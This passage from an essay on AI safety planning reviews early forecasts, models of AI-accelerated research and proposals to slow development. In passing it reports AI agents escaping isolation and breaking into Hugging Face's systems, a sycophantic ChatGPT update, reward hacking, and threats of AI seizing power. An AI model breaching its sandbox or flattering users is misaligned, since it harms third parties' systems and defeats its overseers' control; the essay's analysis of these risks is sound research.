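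AI reached mass consumer use before anyone had solved the main safety problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using it every week. Yudkowsky had said that the safety problem had to be solved before general AI existed, "not afterward". His chapter had little advice for a company whose imperfect product was already popular.

Some of the 2016 work proved useful in a new form. Amodei and colleagues had worried that developers would be unable to check every action of a system thoroughly and would rely on signals that were easier to collect, such as whether a user seemed happy with an office a robot had cleaned. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a signal of this kind, had probably contributed.

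Planners also misjudged the cost and concentration of computing. Yudkowsky thought that people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, and would not need "large visible installations". He doubted that regulating supercomputers would help much, because laptops would soon be as powerful. But the most capable models have required enormous data centres full of specialised chips that very few companies can make. This made access to computing easier to control than expected, and in October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such controls help less once a developer has published a model, because running a copy takes far less computing than training the original.

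On a related point, he wrote, "The better the computing hardware, the less understanding you need to build an AI," which is close to what happened. He did not foresee how much computing power it would take to replace understanding, and the amount turned out to matter a great deal for policy.

### A list of surprises from 2020

Nearly fourteen years after Yudkowsky finished his draft, Kokotajlo (2020) tried to write down what the plans might be missing. His post on the AI Impacts website, *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, lists developments that might occur before advanced AGI and would matter for AI safety or policy. He called it a speculative brainstorm and preferred to include too much rather than too little.

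Several entries look accurate now. He listed AI that understands human language, including concepts such as "moral" and "honest", and added that software able to complete code might greatly increase programmers' output. He noted that chip production was becoming concentrated in a few places, which might let one country, or a few together, control AI research. He also listed a convincing real-world failure of alignment, which he thought could motivate people to do more about the risk. The Hugging Face attack is a reasonable candidate for such a failure.

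The same list includes nanofactories, asteroid mining, trained brain tissue growing in a dish and a world government. Not every success was a long-range forecast, since OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs and simple code, three weeks before Kokotajlo posted his list. He foresaw several uses of language software but expected it to be narrow, and no entry describes a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

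The post included a button that generated a random future from probabilities the reader chose. Kokotajlo warned that it ignored correlations. If a reader gives better persuasion software and automatic programming a 30% chance each, the button will produce both in 9% of futures. But if one advance in language models would bring about both, the right figure is closer to 30%, and the surprises arrived in roughly this way. Kokotajlo suggested generating five years at a time and revising the probabilities after each step, which makes the list more like an adaptive plan.

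Some people argue that human-level AI would itself be a black swan, in which case a longer list cannot help. On this view, nobody knows which trends lead to it or what form it will take, and people might not recognise the first example. Familiar stories, such as that of a machine that turns the world into paperclips, can make planning worse, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. People should therefore prepare for human-level AI to arrive at a wide range of dates and in many forms.

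The advice is sound, but the label "black swan" does not fit human-level AI well. People have discussed the possibility for decades, so it is a grey swan to anyone who has read those discussions. The argument works better for the form the technology takes. A planner in 2006 who expected human-level AI could still have been astonished to find people approaching it by training a network to predict the next word.

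### Foresight, the wrong kind of machine, or hindsight

Supporters of the early work can say that it named problems before they were urgent and trained people to deal with them. *Concrete Problems* gave engineers a lasting vocabulary, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its list of problems eight years later. Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems*, went on to lead Anthropic. *Superintelligence* reached people with money to give. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended the book as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing everything in it.

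Others think the early writers focused on the wrong kind of system. Yudkowsky's chapter is good evidence for this. He wrote that expecting layered neural networks trained by backpropagation to be intelligent was like alchemy, because believers in the method could not explain why it should work. Today's leading models are networks of this kind. He was wrong about which method would succeed but right that it could succeed without being understood, since people still cannot explain much of what these networks do.

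The safety work that depended least on a particular AI design has lasted best. Amodei and colleagues wrote mostly about agents that learn from rewards, but they expected similar problems in other kinds of AI, and those problems did appear. Their example of a single cleaning robot was still too simple. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that later researchers widened the field to include monitoring and effects on whole systems. In July 2026 the danger came from many agents working together, and imagining a single robot would reveal little about that.

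The objection from hindsight also applies to the table above. Someone who already knows about the Hugging Face attack will notice the sentence about defeating security and pass over the pages on molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was especially worried that nanocomputers might let someone build an unfriendly AI by brute force, and there are still no nanocomputers. A fairer test would have independent judges extract every checkable claim from these works, mix in claims by other writers of the same years, and hide the names. Without that comparison, the table shows that the early writers were right about some important things, but not that they were better forecasters than their critics.

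The evidence most strongly supports the claim about naming problems, because reward hacking and failures of isolation followed from the pressure to achieve a goal, which many different designs share. Predictions that relied on a particular route to AI did much worse. Experienced forecasters badly underestimated AI progress over only three years, so a planner in 2006 could hardly have been expected to know which route AI would take.

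### Whether planning changed anything

A correct prediction is useful only to people who act on it. Judging whether the early plans made AI safer would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without them.

The best case to examine may be learning from human preferences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, another author of *Concrete Problems*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. But other researchers had already been working on similar methods, so somebody would probably have developed it anyway. A fair estimate of the credit is

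benefit of the plan = years gained × harm prevented per year

If the method prevents 100 serious incidents a year and would otherwise have arrived three years later, the plan prevented 300 incidents, however long people continue to use the method. The plan's net effect could even be negative, because the method also made chatbots much more attractive to customers, which brought money into AI development and may have left less time to solve the remaining problems.

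Internal company documents written before the outcome was known could show that a developer delayed a release or added a safeguard because of a test that safety researchers had devised, as Anthropic did in 2025 under its if-then commitments. This would establish that planning changed a decision. To learn whether the decision reduced harm, researchers could compare developers that had similar models but adopted a precaution, such as trip wires, at different times. If escapes fell at each company soon after it adopted the precaution, and not before, planning would deserve some of the credit. All the companies would have to look for escapes equally hard and report them in the same way, or the most careful one would appear to have the worst record.

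The attack on Hugging Face counts against a generous estimate of what this planning achieved. Researchers had been warning for twenty years that isolation might fail, and ten years before the attack they had described how to use an agent's first small violation as an alarm. OpenAI had evidence of the violations for weeks and let the tests continue.

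## Does faster technological change shorten the useful horizon?

If AI systems take over research and speed up invention, a safety plan written in 2026 for 2046 may go out of date much faster than one written in 2006 for 2026. Twenty calendar years could then bring as much new technology, and as many surprises, as a hundred years at the earlier pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that something like this is likely.

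### A century of invention in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. Astronauts land on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People don't think any faster, so it is as if the century had run at its normal speed but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

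The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster, because the models are improving and companies are buying more chips to run them. They expect AI systems to collectively do as much research as people within two decades, and perhaps within one. After that, they argue, total research effort will grow roughly as fast as the AI contribution.

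More effort does not bring progress in proportion, so they use a formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4 because people find the easy ideas first. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make technology grow ten times faster for a decade, effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at the start (21.5^0.75 is 10) and then grow by 40% a year. By the end of the decade, effort would be about 620 times its original level.

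In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches human effort. Over ten years, it grows by a factor of about ten million, which the formula converts into more than 300 years of progress. If effort only roughly doubled each year, a decade would still produce a century of progress.

The result depends heavily on how much research can be done at the same time. An AI system might design a drug trial in minutes, but the patients would still need months or years to respond. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do in parallel, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, and they admit that the case "no longer seems clear". Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort grows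 steadily, the average is about seven times today's pace, or seventy years of progress in ten. This estimate doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

Some evidence supports the gloomier version. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looks at experiments with groups of AI agents and finds that larger groups solve many problems sooner but gain very little on harder ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to worries about bottlenecks by arguing that mathematics, software and computational biology could advance quickly even if slower fields held back the rest. That would keep their average up, but it would not reassure a safety planner, who worries about software and biology in particular.

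### Twenty years of change in four

The basic conversion is simple:

calendar years = years of change at the past pace ÷ speed-up

If technology changes at five times its past pace, twenty years of change happen in four. A twenty-year plan that ends in 2046 would have to cover a hundred years of change at the past pace if the speed-up began at once, or sixty if it began in 2036. Suppose that at the past pace, a new technology has a 5% chance each year of upsetting the plan. The cumulative chance would reach 64% after twenty years at the past pace, but after only four years at the faster pace. Over the full twenty years at the faster pace, it would be more than 99%.

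Faster technological change reduces how far ahead planners can see, but it leaves many of their lead times unchanged. If technology advances five times faster and a weapons treaty still takes ten years to come into force, the treaty may by then have missed what would once have been fifty years of change in the weapons. Some hazards would not speed up, however. Better chips will not make the sea rise five times faster, so the engineer of a sea wall can keep a long horizon.

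MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want some work to start sooner. The challenges they expect include AI systems that seize power, people who use AI to do the same, new weapons such as drone swarms and engineered pathogens, disputes over the rights of digital beings, and a race for resources in space. They also list unknown unknowns. They accept that a superintelligence on our side could handle some of these problems when the time comes, but others will arrive before such a system exists, and some opportunities will close early. For example, rivals can agree to share power more easily while none of them knows who will win.

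Slow institutions also take time to reform. In 2020, US regulators held the meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times faster, a month's delay would span ten months of change at the current pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing such obstacles now, building AI tools that help officials make decisions, and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. None of these steps requires predicting a specific invention. Their proposal to start writing property law for space is riskier, because it depends on correctly guessing which dispute will matter.

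### Why the effects may still take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly even if it advances rapidly in the laboratory. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to take as long to reorganise around AI, and longer still in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can kill people. On this view, most of the dangers will grow slowly enough for planners to watch them develop.

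The slow-adoption argument is strong for harms that depend on adoption, such as job losses or a power grid that cannot run without AI, but weak for harms that need only one user. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face having to adopt them. AI research is also an exception to slow adoption, because a handful of companies do most of the advanced work and are very keen to use their own products.

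CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this use as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of researchers' existing software tools. Until recently, outsiders had little evidence beyond the companies' own statements.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on November 5, 2026. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If both estimates are right, the pace without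 AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most useful evidence from the published version. METR's measure covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive. METR treats that figure as very weak evidence, and the company as a whole plainly did not move 12 times faster.

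Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. If the doubled pace continued, a plan running to 2046 would have to cover forty years of AI progress at the old rate. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but says it has little confidence in that conclusion.

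### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Doubling the pace of technological change is far from runaway acceleration. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists examine the difference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which presents simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. In a note for METR (2026), two of them say they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years.

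The growth formula above shows what the answer depends on. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, the number of chips stays fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to the quality of the software. Replacing S with A gives

growth rate = α · A^(λ−β)

Each improvement takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values (λ = 0.75, β = 2.4) imply that the loop would slow down, but those values describe the whole economy, and software may be much easier to improve than the average technology. Their forecast does not depend on the loop, because they expect growing computing power to supply much of the extra effort.

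In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's later report does not refute his estimate, because a weak loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself.

The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, also finds that the most explosive kind of growth, in which capability would approach infinity by a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He points out that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. A twenty-year plan can still fail long before capability approaches infinity, but a year-long cycle gives people a year to react to each result.

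*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, takes the contrary view and warns that automated research could squeeze years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and companies could add the equivalent of millions by copying a system that does the same job. The paper acknowledges diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but reads the preliminary evidence as suggesting that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome them. Naam's doubts about large groups of agents apply here, because a million copies would accomplish far less than a million researchers if they all got stuck on the same problem.

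### Forecasts that fall on both sides of 2040

Forecasts of these developments differ by decades. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, expect AI to automate the coding work of a leading AI company around the end of this decade. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI.

The two dates refer to different events. The institute asked when most of its panellists would agree that AI was better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more than writing code. The 2050 figure also assumes that this happens before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. Together, the answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. So some of the gap would remain even if both groups expected the same events.

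Estimates can also move in either direction. In February 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in mid-2030, as MacAskill and Moorhouse noted. By July 2026, the median had moved to October 2032. Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Experienced forecasters misjudged AI badly over three years, so a planner has little reason to rely entirely on one of these dates.

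### Planning for the next few years

Holden Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting" in 2022, in which planners assume that transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one and work out what people should do. He imagined a company called Magma that could soon build such a system, and asked how Magma should train and test it. He was not predicting that this would happen soon. The assumption lets people discuss existing training methods and institutions, and they can revise their answers as the world changes.

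Annual planning can already be too slow. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors published the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and had issued an update by October, because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). In between, the best systems' scores on one very hard set of exam questions rose from about 5% to about 25%.

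Nearcasting assumes that few important surprises will arrive before the events being planned for. That is reasonable over two or three years at the old pace of change. At five times that pace, three years would bring fifteen years' worth of change, and a planner could look only about seven months ahead without facing more novelty than before. A government that planned only this way would also never start work on a treaty or train a new generation of inspectors. If advanced AI then did not arrive until 2045, the government would have spent two decades on short-term measures.

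### Spreading effort over fast and slow worlds

A planner who cannot decide which date to plan for can divide the money between projects. Suppose a safety fund can support two projects. The first trains specialists and builds a laboratory, and produces results only after ten years. With the whole budget, it would prevent 10,000 deaths in a slow world, but none in a fast world, where the danger arrives before the ten years are up. The second improves the tests that developers already use, and with the whole budget would prevent 4,000 deaths in either world. If the probability of the fast world is p, giving the first project the whole budget prevents (1 − p) × 10,000 deaths on average, which is more than the second project's 4,000 if p is below 60%.

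This seems to call for putting everything into one project or the other, but the first pounds usually do more good than the last. Suppose that a quarter of the budget achieves half of what the whole budget would, so that benefits rise with the square root of spending. The best division is then

ten-year share ÷ short-term share = ((1 − p) × 10,000 ÷ 4,000)²

| Chance of the fast world | Best share for the ten-year project | Average deaths prevented by the best division | By the better project alone |
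|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 8,940 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 61% | 6,400 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 20% | 4,470 | 4,000 |

Even a fund that is 80% sure technological change will be fast should give a fifth of its money to the project that would be worthless in that case. Advisers who disagree about dates can therefore support many of the same grants.

Slow worlds also give people more time to act later. If the danger is 25 years away, the fund can start the ten-year project in 2036 and still finish early. Starting now matters most if the danger arrives between about ten and twenty years from now, so the figures above somewhat overstate the value of the long project. They also leave out surprises that change more than the date of the danger. If a new invention made the specialists' training obsolete, the project would fail in the slow world too.

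Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND has recommended the United States spend money now to preserve its freedom of action, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold.

### Slowing development so that planning can keep up

Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to greet another tree. In an essay of September 12, 2026, he proposed slowing AI development and called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Hinton and others likewise suggest limiting how fast capabilities grow in their September paper.

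How much time a slowdown gains depends on how fast technology is already advancing. Suppose a dangerous capability is six years away at the past pace, and a safeguard against it takes five years to build. At double the pace, the capability arrives in three years, two years before the safeguard. Slowing to 1.2 times the past pace would let both arrive in five years. If the pace had already reached five times, the capability would be about 14 months away, and halving the pace would gain only another 14 months. A slowdown meant to gain planning time is therefore more useful if it starts early.

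The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Opponents of a slowdown have several good arguments. Sick people would wait longer for treatments that AI might discover. Countries that refused to take part could pull ahead. Companies might keep collecting chips during a slowdown and then advance more suddenly when it ended. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, society already has most of the time it needs.

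A speed limit would also be hard to enforce, because it needs a measure of speed that outsiders can check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that the missing details could help others go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves rivals and governments unable to verify the pace themselves. METR's study period also included the weeks after Amodei's essay, and METR found the company moving at twice its old speed.

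A more modest option is to build the means of slowing down without yet using them. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, separate the letter's argument into the claims that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, and that an option to pace it is a good response. A government that doubts the first claim could still want the option, because methods of verifying an agreement may take years to develop and would arrive too late if work began only after everyone was convinced.

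Pacing is based on the assumption that the worst surprises will come from the technology people slow down, and it would do nothing about a natural pandemic. For dangers from that technology, it requires less foresight than the other approaches, because extra time can help against a danger that nobody has described. But somebody has to use the time to look for such dangers and build defences, which OpenAI failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.
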